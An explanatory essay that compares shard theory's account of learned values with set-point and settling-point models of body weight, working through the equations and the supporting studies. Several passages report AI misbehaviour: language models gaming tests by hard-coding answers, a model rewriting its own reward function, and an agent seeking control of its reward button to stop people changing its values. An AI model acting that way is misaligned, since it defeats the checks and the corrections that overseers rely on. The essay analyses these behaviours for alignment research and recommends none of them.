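# Learned values as a settling point among competing heuristics: shard theory compared with physiological regulation

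## Reinforcement learning, and two ways a quantity can stay steady

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more common. Agents trained this way can pursue an outcome very reliably. For example, one wins at chess, and another finds the exit of a maze from any starting square. If an agent reliably pursues something, must it contain a record of what it pursues?

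Some AI safety researchers expect an agent to have a single internal objective that its choices serve in every situation. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, holds that an agent need not have one. Its values could consist of many learned leanings, each active only in certain situations, and those values could stay steady because of how the leanings balance.

Physiologists have had a similar dispute about body weight since the 1970s. Adults stay at roughly the same weight for long periods, although what they eat varies a great deal from day to day. Either the brain holds a target weight and corrects departures from it, or weight settles where energy intake equals energy expenditure. Pope and Turner don't frame their theory in these terms, so any lesson carried over from physiology to trained agents is an inference and needs its own argument. But the arithmetic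 of the weight case is simple, and it shows that an observer learns little about the cause by watching a quantity stay steady or return after a disturbance.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a small robot is learning to find its charging dock in a flat. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action open to it, given what it observes. In current systems a neural network implements the policy, so changing the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) changes the policy.

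*Reward* is the number that the scoring rule returns, say 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. The training procedure uses this number, but the robot may never observe it. A *reinforcement update* is the change that the training procedure then makes to the weights. When the reward is higher than expected, the update makes the robot more likely to repeat the preceding actions in similar situations, and when the reward is lower than expected, less likely.

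An *activation* is the value that a unit inside the network takes while the network processes a particular input. Unlike weights, which persist from one input to the next, activations change with what the robot sees. *Context* means everything about the present situation that can affect the activations, such as the camera image and the time since the last charge or, for a language model, the text so far.

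A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Suppose the dock stood in the kitchen throughout training and the owner later moves it to the hall. The owner can now see whether the robot had been heading for the dock or for the kitchen, which was impossible to tell before the move because both policies produced the same runs.

### A target in the brain

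A *set point* is a target value that a system stores and compares with its current state to produce a correction. A thermostat has one, for example. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues, 2014) uses a car's cruise control to illustrate the theory that the body has a set point too. The control system gives the engine more fuel uphill and brakes downhill, so the car keeps the speed the driver chose.

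The idea that body fat works like this goes back to the physiologist G. C. Kennedy in 1953. As Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, describe it, Kennedy suggested that fat tissue gives off a signal, that the brain senses the signal and compares it with a target level of fatness, and that any discrepancy changes how much the animal eats or how much energy it spends until signal and target agree again. (Kennedy's own word was "lipostasis"; he did not use the phrase "body fat regulation", according to *Fat-free mass and resting metabolic rate are determinants of energy intake*.)

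More than forty years later, biologists discovered leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and that acts on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. People who lack working leptin because of a mutation eat enormous amounts and become very obese. This strongly supported the existence of Kennedy's signal but not, at least not directly, the existence of his target, because leptin indicates how much fat there is, not how much there should be. The physical carrier of a set point inside a system is its *reference signal*, and nobody has identified one for body weight. Speakman and colleagues describe the set point only as "presumably encoded in the brain", and Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, note that its molecular nature is still unknown.

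The theory also has trouble explaining why most adults in western countries gain weight through most of their lives, why obesity has risen steeply since the 1980s, and why weight varies with social class, marriage and hours of television. A defender can reply that the set point has moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a set point that shifts with all of these is no longer "set".

### The level of a lake

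The rival idea is that a quantity can stay steady without a target. Rain runs into a lake, and the deeper the water at the outlet, the faster it flows out. The lake rises after a wet year, or falls after a dry one, until outflow matches inflow again. Its level can hold steady for years and recover from every storm, though nothing in the lake specifies what the level should be. A level like this, which results from opposing influences and has no stored target, is called a *settling point*.

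Speakman and colleagues' condition is that one of the two flows depends on the level and the other does not. If neither depended on the level, the lake would fill or drain without limit as soon as rain and outflow differed. The independent flow determines where the level settles, so more rain means a higher lake. The level also depends on the outlet, since a wider one lowers the lake even if the weather stays the same.

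For body weight, food is the rain, stored tissue is the lake and energy expenditure is the outflow. Expenditure rises with stored tissue because a heavier body has more tissue to maintain and more mass to move. The same distinction appears elsewhere in physiology, sometimes under other names. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* contrasts a set point for blood haemoglobin with a "balance point" that is not fixed in advance.

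Speakman and colleagues describe a person who weighs 70 kg, eats 12 megajoules (MJ) a day, about 2,900 kilocalories, and expends the same amount. The person then goes on a diet of 9 MJ a day. At first the body is 3 MJ short each day and burns fat and lean tissue to make up the difference. That tissue used energy, so expenditure falls as it is lost, and the weight loss stops when expenditure reaches 9 MJ. When the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, there is at first a daily surplus of 3 MJ. Tissue accumulates and expenditure rises until it reaches 12 MJ again, at which point the body is back in its original state.

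The person's weight fell and then recovered because they ate 12, then 9, then 12. The case includes no preferred weight, and no signal from the fat stores to the appetite. To someone who saw only the weight, though, the body would seem to have returned to a preferred weight after being forced away from it.

### The two systems as equations

Write *S* for body weight in kilograms, *I* for energy intake per day, and *k* for the energy that each kilogram costs per day. The passive system is then

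rate of change of stored energy = *I* − *kS*

The weight stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so the settling point is *S\** = *I*/*k*. A person who stays at 70 kg on 12 MJ a day has *k* = 12/70, or about 0.17 MJ per kilogram per day. If *I* falls to 9 MJ a day, the weight settles at 9 ÷ (12/70) = 52.5 kg.

Now add a controller of Kennedy's kind. Let *R* be the stored target and *g* the gain, meaning how much extra the person eats per day for each kilogram below target:

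rate of change of stored energy = *I* + *g*(*R* − *S*) − *kS*

Setting this to zero gives *S\** = (*I* + *gR*)/(*k* + *g*). Here *I* is what the person would eat when on target, and the diet lowers it by 3 MJ. With *R* = 70 and *g* = 3*k*, the person's weight on the diet settles at 65.6 kg. At that weight, hunger adds back 2.25 of the 3 MJ, so the person eats 11.25 MJ.

The controller also makes weight approach its resting value faster. In both systems, the remaining distance shrinks by a constant fraction per day. That fraction is proportional to the factor multiplying *S*, which is *k* in the first system and *k* + *g* in the second, so with *g* = 3*k* the approach is four times as fast. In *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, Hall, Sacks and colleagues (2011) estimate that weight takes about a year to cover half the distance after a change of intake, and the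 passive column here uses that figure.

| | No target | Target of 70 kg, *g* = 3*k* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight before the diet | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| Weight at which the diet levels off | 52.5 kg | 65.6 kg |
| Food eaten per day at that weight | 9 MJ | 11.25 MJ |
| Weight long after the diet | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| Time to cover half the distance | 12 months | 3 months |

Even with a target of 70 stored in the brain, the weight does not return to 70 while the diet lasts. A controller that pushes in proportion to the error always leaves some error when there is a steady opposing push. So a weight that shifts when conditions change doesn't rule out a target.

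All these figures are illustrative, since real energy expenditure is not proportional to weight. A body would still use much of the same energy at a lower weight. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau after Calorie Restriction, GLP-1 Receptor Agonism*, puts the change at only about 25 kilocalories per day for each kilogram, whereas the proportional figure, 12/70 of a megajoule, is 41. No single value of *k* fits everybody either, since the 2011 model predicted that people who started with more fat would lose more for the same cut in food.

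### Why the path of one variable settles nothing

The second equation multiplies out to (*I* + *gR*) − (*k* + *g*)*S*, which, like the first, is a constant minus another constant times the weight. A record of someone's weight over time, however long and precise, can at best be used to work out the two constants. It can't show whether the first constant reflects only food or also a target, or whether the second reflects only the energy that tissue uses or also a controller.

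A passive twin, with no target and no appetite control, can weigh exactly the same as the person with the target every day, even while the food supply changes. The twin expends 4*k* per kilogram and eats 48 MJ a day, so its weight settles at 70 kg. If its food is cut by 3 MJ a day, its weight falls to 65.6 kg, and it returns to 70 kg when the food is restored.

No such human exists, because nobody who weighs 70 kg burns 48 MJ a day. We know this from outside the weight record, through measurements of energy expenditure such as the 592 that Speakman and colleagues used to estimate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 MJ a year, or about 14 MJ a day. Once *k* is known independently, we can rule out the passive twin, and any part of the second constant that exceeds *k* must be some other kind of response to weight.

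Even knowing *k* doesn't tell us whether that response involves a *target*, because *R* appears in the equation only inside the sum *I* + *gR*. A target of 70 kg with a basic intake of 12 MJ gives the same behaviour as a target of 80 kg with a basic intake of 6.9 MJ. A person with no target at all would also behave the same way if their appetite were 48 MJ at zero weight (a hypothetical value that marks where the straight line starts) and fell by *g* for every kilogram carried. In this last case, feedback from weight to eating still pushes weight back towards 70 kg, even though the value 70 isn't stored anywhere.

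Physiologists have built models of this sort. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes one that Wirtshafter and Davis published in 1977 under the name "settling point". In it, a constant stimulus to eat is added to a feedback signal from body weight, and the sum drives eating and expenditure. An engineer could call the constant stimulus a reference without changing the mathematics. De Castro and Plunkett's general model of intake, which Speakman and colleagues describe, has no set point for weight. It treats eating as the weighted sum of many physiological, social and environmental influences, only some of which respond in turn to what the person eats. When de Castro doubled one environmental influence in a simulation, the simulated weight fluctuated and then settled 7 per cent higher. The model predicts that a person would return to that new weight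 after losing some of it.

A weight can be passive, held by feedback without a target, or held by feedback around a target. The path of the weight alone can't distinguish these cases. Knowing *k* distinguishes the first from the other two. To establish the third, researchers would have to find the reference signal and show that changing it alone moves the level.

### Getting at the parts

An ordinary diet is a poor way to measure *g*. People on diets eat more as the months go by, which could be due to hunger growing as weight falls or to resolve weakening. *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the body lose glucose in the urine. Patients on it run an energy deficit of which they are not directly aware, so weakening resolve can't explain why they eat more. In a year-long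 placebo-controlled trial with 153 patients on the drug, appetite rose by about 100 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost, more than three times the matching fall in expenditure. The choice of *g* = 3*k* above is based on that ratio. The researchers calculated intake with a mathematical method instead of measuring it directly, so the figure depends on the method's accuracy.

Hall's 2023 preprint takes this further by fitting the controller equation to average weight curves from several treatments. (Hall writes *k* for the appetite gain, which is *g* here, and ε for the change in energy expenditure per kilogram, which is *k* here.) For a two-year trial of calorie restriction, the best fit was a steady effort to eat 830 fewer kilocalories a day, against an appetite that rose by 82 kilocalories a day per kilogram lost. By the linear formula, the loss should level off at 830/(82 + 25), a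 little under 8 kg. Without the appetite term it would be 830/25, or 33 kg. Semaglutide, tirzepatide and gastric bypass surgery all gave appetite gains between 48 and 58, and the fitted model has weight levelling off after about two years, against about one year for the dieters. Lower gains lengthen the delay because the time to level off in the equation depends on *k* + *g*, not on the strength of the treatment.

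These are fits with adjustable parameters, and Hall calls them preliminary. They also can't show whether the brain uses a target weight. Hall's equation measures weight loss from each group's starting weight, so the starting weight takes the place of *R*. But Hall chose to subtract the starting weight, and the fit doesn't require the brain to do the same.

Rats allow a cleaner cut. Bar, Karin and colleagues (2023), in *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism*, went back to an experiment from 1986 in which Harris and colleagues fed female rats by tube for 20 days, at 40, 100 or 160 per cent of normal intake, and then let them eat freely. During tube feeding the rat's appetite has no say in what it eats, so the fat it ends up with measures one half of the loop: fat as a result of food. Once the rat eats freely, each day's meals at each day's level of fat measure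 the other half: food as a result of fat. On release the underfed rats ate more than normal and then tapered off as their fat returned, and the overfed ones did the reverse. The person in the 12–9–12 case does nothing like that, but goes straight back to 12 and stays there. Free-feeding rats are therefore not a lake. (The first half of the loop rests on three data points, which is thin, though hardly anyone doubts that more food makes a fatter rat.)

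Bar and colleagues then derived a rule from the two halves. If a treatment alters how food turns into fat, as exercise and cold do, fat and eating should move in opposite directions. If it alters appetite at a given level of fat, as blocking leptin does, they should move together. They collected 90 such interventions on rodents from 67 publications, and the results broadly matched the prediction, though a few experiments lacked the expected temporary overshoot or undershoot in eating. Both fat and eating had to be measured to tell which half a treatment had affected. Bar and colleagues call the resting level where the two halves meet an "operating point" rather than a set point or a settling point. That seems right, because they have shown feedback and their equations contain no target.

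Keijer and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the two theories in humans, because experimenters cannot change one variable at a time. They put more trust in mouse studies. In their own, mice reached the weight associated with their most recent diet, high-fat or low-fat, regardless of what they had eaten before. They conclude that there is no set point, but this is too strong. The mice adjusted their eating to compensate in part for the change of diet, as they would under a controller with modest gain, whose resting weight, (*I* + *gR*)/(*k* + *g*), also changes with the current diet. The results do count against a target that holds weight exactly, or one that a period of rich food permanently raises.

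The other obstacle is measurement. Müller and colleagues describe a study of healthy people under controlled overfeeding and underfeeding, in which two methods of calculating the same energy balance differed by 800 to 1,000 kilocalories a day. By the canagliflozin figure, that is as large as the appetite response to losing 8 to 10 kg. By contrast, a researcher who has a neural network can read every weight and activation exactly, and can change any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

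## How reinforcement is said to build values out of heuristics

Physiologists have to infer the parts of weight control from outside the body. Pope and Turner instead proposed what the parts of an agent's values are, and how training makes them, before looking for them in a network. They started with humans because they are the only general intelligences known to have developed values that other humans find acceptable. Studying how a child comes to care about things might therefore help us understand how a trained machine would.

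Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Introducing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan asked whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent utility or look more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory is an argument for the second possibility.

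### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes may determine the large-scale layout of the cortex, but its local connections start out more or less random.

They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts when a prediction fails. Engineers call this *self-supervised learning*, because the right answers come from the data rather than from human labels. Over time it produces a *world model*, the person's working knowledge of what exists and what leads to what.

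Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Its inborn reward circuitry responds to simple things such as sugar on the tongue. When it fires, a process called *credit assignment* picks out the thoughts and actions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations.

Much of shard theory depends on its assumption about learning from scratch. Researchers have trouble finding where a trained network represents the concept of a tree, and Pope and Turner think the same problem limits what the genome can specify in a brain. In their view, a child's concept of death forms at no predictable place in the cortex, so genes can't hardwire a connection from that concept to fear. If they are right, genes can shape most human values only indirectly, by setting up the reward circuitry and the learning that follows.

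Here, a *heuristic* is a learned influence on decisions of the form "in situations like this, lean towards that". Pope and Turner call any such contextual influence a *value*, a broader use of the word than the everyday one, which includes a taste for juice as well as a commitment to honesty. A *shard* is a group of contextually activated heuristics that grew from similar past reinforcement, and a *subshard* is one component of a shard. The context includes a person's thoughts as well as their surroundings, so thinking of an absent friend can activate a shard, much as seeing the friend does.

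CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, uses friendship as its example. A friend smiles, which triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a friendship shard.

### From a reflex to a bid

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. They offer it as speculation about mechanism and haven't traced the steps in a real child's brain.

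At first the baby grabs whatever is in reach. One day she grabs a juice pouch, some juice reaches her tongue, and the sugar activates her reward circuitry. Credit assignment strengthens what came just before, which leaves her with something close to a reflex to grab a juice pouch when one is in front of her.

Meanwhile, predictive learning is improving her world model, which comes to include juice pouches as things that still exist when she can't see them. The concept of juice can then trigger grabbing, which previously required a patch of colour in the middle of her view.

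Now suppose the pouch is behind her. She fidgets, happens to turn round, sees the pouch and drinks. This time the reward also strengthens her tendency to turn round, at least when her world model places juice behind her. She now has two subshards, which chain together because turning round creates the situation that activates the grabbing heuristic.

The world model can also predict the result of a movement that she hasn't made yet, so reinforcement can favour a general heuristic of making whichever movement she expects to bring juice. This is less clumsy than a separate heuristic for every position of the pouch. It is also a crude form of planning, which improves as she grows and comes to serve other purposes too.

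By then she also has shards for playing with toys and for the company of adults. Several shards may be active at once and favour different plans, but she can carry out only one. Pope and Turner call the process that selects one "bidding". A *bid* is an active heuristic or shard's push for or against an action or plan. For example, the juice shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice.

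Reinforcement also shapes how a heuristic influences her plans. If remembering the taste of juice has often swayed her towards going to the kitchen, the memory will tend to come up when she is deciding what to do. A tactic that has never occurred has never been reinforced, so it is no more likely to appear than any other random tactic. Shard theory therefore differs greatly from theories in which the mind contains several small planners, each pursuing its own goal.

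### Why the bid is for juice and not for reward

Pope and Turner think the juice shard usually won't push for sugar reward, even though sugar reward created it. When the baby turned and grabbed the juice, her decision relied on the concept of juice. She had no heuristic of the form "if this will activate my reward circuitry, do it", so credit assignment could not strengthen one.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies the same reasoning to machines. In its example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and put it in bins. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. Turner asks why it would then want to seize the button, given that training never strengthened a desire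 for button presses.

The arithmetic of training supports part of this. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind that Turner discusses, the update after an action is

change in weights = *α*(*R* − *b*) × **d**

Here *α* is a fixed step size, *R* is the reward received, and *b* is the reward expected. The vector **d** is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the log probability of that action in that situation. Reward affects only the number that multiplies **d**, so a reward 2 above expectation moves the weights twice as far as a reward 1 above it, but in the same direction. Turner therefore compares reward to a step size that varies between examples.

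Turner originally argued that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. The equation shows that this is not true in general, and he corrected it in November 2022. Suppose the tendency to grab includes a term *wx*, where *x* is the activity of a unit that represents "this will be rewarding" and *w* is the strength of its connection to grabbing. If *w* is 0, the unit has no influence on the decision. But the update to *w* is proportional to *x*, so if the unit was active, *w* rises above 0 after a rewarded grab, and the thought of reward will contribute next time.

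So thoughts of reward must have been absent, or at least inactive, during the decision, not just without influence on it. That seems a safe assumption for a baby, but it is much less safe for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### The dispute over reward

Turner defines a *reward optimiser* by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward internally. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly from experience. Programs such as AlphaZero work differently, searching ahead through possible moves for those most likely to win.

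Textbooks contain theorems showing that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of estimated values for every possible state and passes high values back from each state to its neighbours. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner argues that no real agent explores so thoroughly, since one that tried every action would soon kill itself.

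A better objection is that training selects for whatever earns high reward, so it should select for agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who pursue it above all else.

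This answer works well for one maze but gets weaker as training broadens, because an agent that solves mazes, writes sonnets and repairs software will find few features common to everything that earned reward, except the reward itself. Turner's essay acknowledges that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward in many situations, while strengthening each task-specific heuristic in only a few. Engineers can also notice an agent that chases its score and change the training, but that safeguard depends on their vigilance rather than on how shards form.

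The type of training algorithm also doesn't determine what the trained network does. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if someone swaps the rewards after training. A network with memory can be trained with the same model-free algorithm, but with its past rewards as input and the levers' rewards swapped occasionally. After training stops and its weights are fixed, this network still follows the reward, switching levers after a few failures. Turner's test doesn't quite apply, because this example has no task apart from the reward, but the example does show that "the algorithm only reinforces" doesn't in general imply "the agent doesn't seek reward".

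Animals can learn to press the button, too. In the 1950s, rats with an electrode in the brain's septum kept pressing a lever that stimulated it until they were exhausted, and ignored food and water even when starving. The rats may have acquired a very strong lever-pressing heuristic and no interest in reward as such, as defenders of shard theory can say, but the lever-pressing looks the same either way. For machines, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do. After that, an agent that cares about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer tidies. Pope notes that such an agent might still want control of the button, to stop other people from changing its values.

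Turner suspects that most people, unless really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, then most people are reward optimisers about pizza by his own definition. But he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing, and he expects reward to be a secondary motive in most agents.

Language models often exploit flaws in their tests. A model asked to write a program, for example, may hard-code the answers that the tests check for. Many people call this "reward hacking" and later took it as a refutation of the argument. Turner replies that the term covers two behaviors. One is *specification gaming*, or finding an unintended way to satisfy a test, which his essay had not addressed. The other is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, which he had argued against. He cites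 an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model had repeated chances to rewrite its own reward function and did so in only a tiny fraction of some 33,000 trials.

The distinction is fair, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment tested for tampering, and an agent could choose every action for the sake of reward without tampering with the reward mechanism. Turner agrees that nobody knows how to test reliably whether an agent acts for the sake of reward, and that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only mean that it wants to do well.

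He has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent would have settled on other aims before it learned what reward was. That argument overlooked the fact that language models know the concept from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that tries to influence its reward signal and picks reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, without instructions or examples that encourage this behaviour.

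### What is being denied

Shard theory allows for goals and foresight. A shard may steer towards a definite object, such as juice, and may use a planner that it shares with every other shard. But Pope and Turner deny that an agent must have a *represented objective*, a single internal encoding of what it pursues, which its choices are computed to achieve in every context.

An agent with a represented objective has one function *U* that assigns each outcome a grade. It chooses the plan whose predicted outcome has the highest grade, whether it is in the kitchen or at the office. It may still eat when hungry and not when full, because "eating while hungry" and "eating while full" are different outcomes and can get different grades. In a shard-based agent, the grade of the same outcome can change with what the agent sees or has in mind. Telling the two agents apart requires holding the expected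 outcomes fixed and varying only the setting.

Without that condition the denial would be empty. Anyone can write a function that takes the whole context as an input and returns whatever the agent prefers there. Such a function describes the agent's choices, but it needn't correspond to anything stored in the agent.

Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. They meant to play down the sophistication of shards, but the two examples differ in a way that matters for the comparison with physiology, because only the thermostat has a set point. A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds food by changing direction less often while the concentration of food is rising, and it needs no stored value for how much food there should be.

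The remark therefore allows individual shards to have set points. A person's tidiness shard might well contain a definite picture of how the desk should look, and activate when the desk departs from it. This would be consistent with the theory as long as no overall target governed how the person trades off tidiness against juice and company. Pope and Turner didn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from what they wrote, so finding one stored target in a network would not refute the theory.

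Other descriptions make shards more intelligent. *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, suggests that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other, which might explain weakness of will and how moral reflection changes people's values. Pope and Turner also accept that some shards plan and reflect, and critics argue that such shards would gradually take over from the rest or merge into one objective. But the juice story doesn't require clever shards that negotiate, and it provides little evidence for them.

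### What the theory explains in people

Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few give the price of the shoes to save a distant one. A single objective that valued each child's life equally would not produce this difference. Pope and Turner argue that the heuristics behind helping formed mostly in the presence of other people, so they activate most strongly when someone in need is near. Turner similarly says that you probably care more about a friend when you can see him.

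Shard theory could also explain why a shopper avoids the sweets aisle. An agent with one fixed ranking of health and sweets could walk down any aisle and simply decide whether to buy sweets. The detour makes sense if seeing sweets strengthens one shard's bids, and if other shards can use the planner to predict this and avoid the aisle.

Framing effects come closest to the test that holds outcomes fixed. People choose differently between the same two medical programmes depending on whether they are described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. One would expect this if wording alone can activate different shards.

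The theory did not predict any of these cases in advance, and each has other explanations. Someone may care less about distant children because help is less certain to reach them. An economist can reproduce the detour with a single utility function in which resisting temptation lowers utility. Framing effects are harder to reconcile with one consistent ranking of outcomes, though they could also occur when someone has a single objective but understands the description poorly. Together, the cases make it plausible that people's values depend on context, but they do not favour shard theory over every other theory in which context matters.

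Pope and Turner go further and propose that many human biases are learned, so genes need not have built them in. Pigeons also show the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it, and Pope and Turner concede that this is evidence against their proposal. A bias found in an animal with such a different brain and life seems less likely to be a product of human learning. Pigeons and people might still both learn it, but anyone who argues this should say which experiences teach it.

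### Genes

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable. The family children grow up in typically made a negligible difference.

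Heritability often rises with age, too. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up some crude reward circuitry before birth and experience did the rest.

In reply, one of the theory's originators said that genes account for about half of a typical trait, values included, and denied that the theory implies a blank slate. The theory is about how genes act. Skill at mathematics is heritable, although evolution can hardly have hardwired algebra, and genes could affect it through how fast certain brain regions learn or how densely they connect. A commenter under *The heritability of human values* made a similar point about artificial networks. An image-recognition network has a designed architecture, with neighbouring pixels connected in a special way, but it still learns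 from scratch because its weights start out random. The same commenter, who did not claim to speak for shard theory, thinks the inborn reward function itself changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty, which would make it unsurprising that heritability increases through childhood.

Miller also objected that if genes can't shape a mature value because they can't "scan" a brain for it, they shouldn't be able to shape a spine or a retina either. But Pope and Turner's argument about inaccessible concepts applies only to things whose location depends on learning, such as the concept of death, and a retina's location is set by the embryo's own growth.

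Their defence works, but if the theory is compatible with nearly any heritability short of complete genetic control, heritability figures can barely test it. The weak effect of family upbringing is also awkward for a theory in which reinforcement builds values, since we would expect siblings in one home to get much of the same reinforcement. Its defenders have to say that siblings' experiences differ in the ways that matter, or that the same experience rewards them differently. Either is possible. Shard theory could also be wrong about people and still describe artificial networks, which have no genome.

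### What was old, and what is missing

Some researchers who accept much of shard theory complain that its true parts are old. In the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate regions specialise in tracking prey, fleeing or attaching to rocks. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour is more urgent. The surrounding circuits suppress all the behaviours by default and release the one with the strongest signal. Accounts of this circuit already used the word "bids". Computer scientists have studied reusable sub-policies that a higher controller switches on and off since at least 1999, and others had already described the human mind as many parts that compete for control. The researchers also complain that new names for these ideas cut newcomers off from the older work.

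One can also read the lamprey as support, since two lines of thought arrived at much the same design. The match isn't exact, because in the lamprey only the strongest bid wins, while Pope and Turner want a plan that can serve several shards at once, such as fetching juice on the way to see a friend. On originality, Turner replies that sceptics of neural networks had always assumed the networks were "a bunch of heuristics", meaning shallow statistical tricks. He was interested in how heuristics interlock to produce intelligence, and in the order in which they form.

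The juice story also leaves out much of how people learn. Children imitate from infancy, and adults take most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others have told or shown them. Someone who has never had a heart attack can give up butter because a leaflet advised it. Such conscious plans can override a habit, as when a person reaches for a carton of juice but stops because it belongs to a colleague, though they can also fail to, as with most diets. Pope and Turner could treat the plan as the bid of a more reflective shard, but they would need to explain how a leaflet gave that shard its strength, since in their theory strength comes from past reinforcement.

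The most serious gap is the lack of numbers. Turner insists that the theory restricts what one should expect, and that a shard can't be used to explain just any action, because shards activate in particular contexts with a particular history. This is true, but Pope and Turner gave no definition precise enough to list the shards in a network, and no rule for how strong a bid is or how the planner combines several bids. Two shard theorists could agree on everything in the juice story and still disagree about what the child does when juice and a favourite aunt appear together.

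Turner later said that he had stopped writing about the theory before getting past its basics. He thought it was more important to find out whether real networks develop several goals that different situations activate, so he turned to experiments, starting with a network that solves mazes. He now thinks the results show that they do, and he still describes both people and AI systems as having many such goals.

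## What it means to call these values a settling point

Calling learned values a settling point could refer to either of two balances in shard theory. The fast one is among the shards competing over a single decision. When juice and a favourite aunt appear together, one shard pushes a child towards the juice and another towards the aunt, and she acts within a second or two. The slow one is among the strengths of those pushes, which form over years as reinforcement changes the underlying heuristics. Evidence for one balance is not evidence for the other.

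No one seems to have made this comparison in print. "Setpoint" and "settling point" are familiar terms in research on motivation. The review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) covers both, but it came out eighteen years before shard theory. Researchers who have modelled something like shards in neural networks borrow mainly from economics and probability theory.

The fast balance resembles the size of a meal, which depends on hunger, company and the smell of the food, and is settled within an hour. The slow balance resembles body weight, which reflects every past meal, much as the strength of a heuristic reflects every past update.

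Physiologists make a similar distinction within appetite. *Fat-free mass and resting metabolic rate are determinants of energy intake* separates episodic signals, which rise and fall around each meal, from tonic signals, which come from lean tissue and fat and change slowly. It proposes that the tonic drive to eat serves to supply the organs with energy, and that a steady body weight is only a consequence. This is a useful parallel for a value that stays steady even though no mechanism targets it. But tonic signals are slowly changing inputs to each meal, whereas reinforcement changes the weight an input gets.

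### The general model of intake

De Castro and Plunkett's 2002 general model of intake is the closest physiological match for the fast balance. It treats intake as a weighted sum of factors, where each weight is the person's responsiveness to that factor. Some factors, such as hunger, are *compensated*, meaning that eating changes them in turn. *Uncompensated* factors, such as the number of people at the table, stay the same however much anyone eats.

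To measure some of these factors, de Castro (2010), in *The Control of Food Intake of Free-living Humans*, drew on diaries in which people recorded everything they ate over seven days of ordinary life. Hunger before a meal had a correlation of 0.30 with the size of the meal, and so did the number of companions, so each accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. Meals in company were 44 per cent larger than meals alone. What someone had eaten on previous days accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in a day's intake, so any physiological correction from one day to the next was weak. (People leave about 20 per cent of their food out of such diaries, though de Castro found much the same correlations whether or not people under-reported.)

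De Castro's simulation had four factors of each kind and started from a stable weight of 60 kg. After one environmental factor doubled, weight settled 7 per cent higher. In further runs with seven different levels of responsiveness to that factor, a more responsive person settled at a higher weight. De Castro chose the parameters arbitrarily, except that the positive and negative responses had to cancel out, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of how much a real person would gain. The simulation shows that a sum of influences can hold one level, and then another when circumstances change, without a target weight.

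Speakman and colleagues stress that the model has no set point for weight, but it may still contain other targets. In de Castro's diagram, heredity determines a "preferred level" for intake and for each factor, and a preferred level that affects behaviour sounds a lot like a small set point. Shard theory allows the same arrangement, as with the tidiness shard and its picture of the desk.

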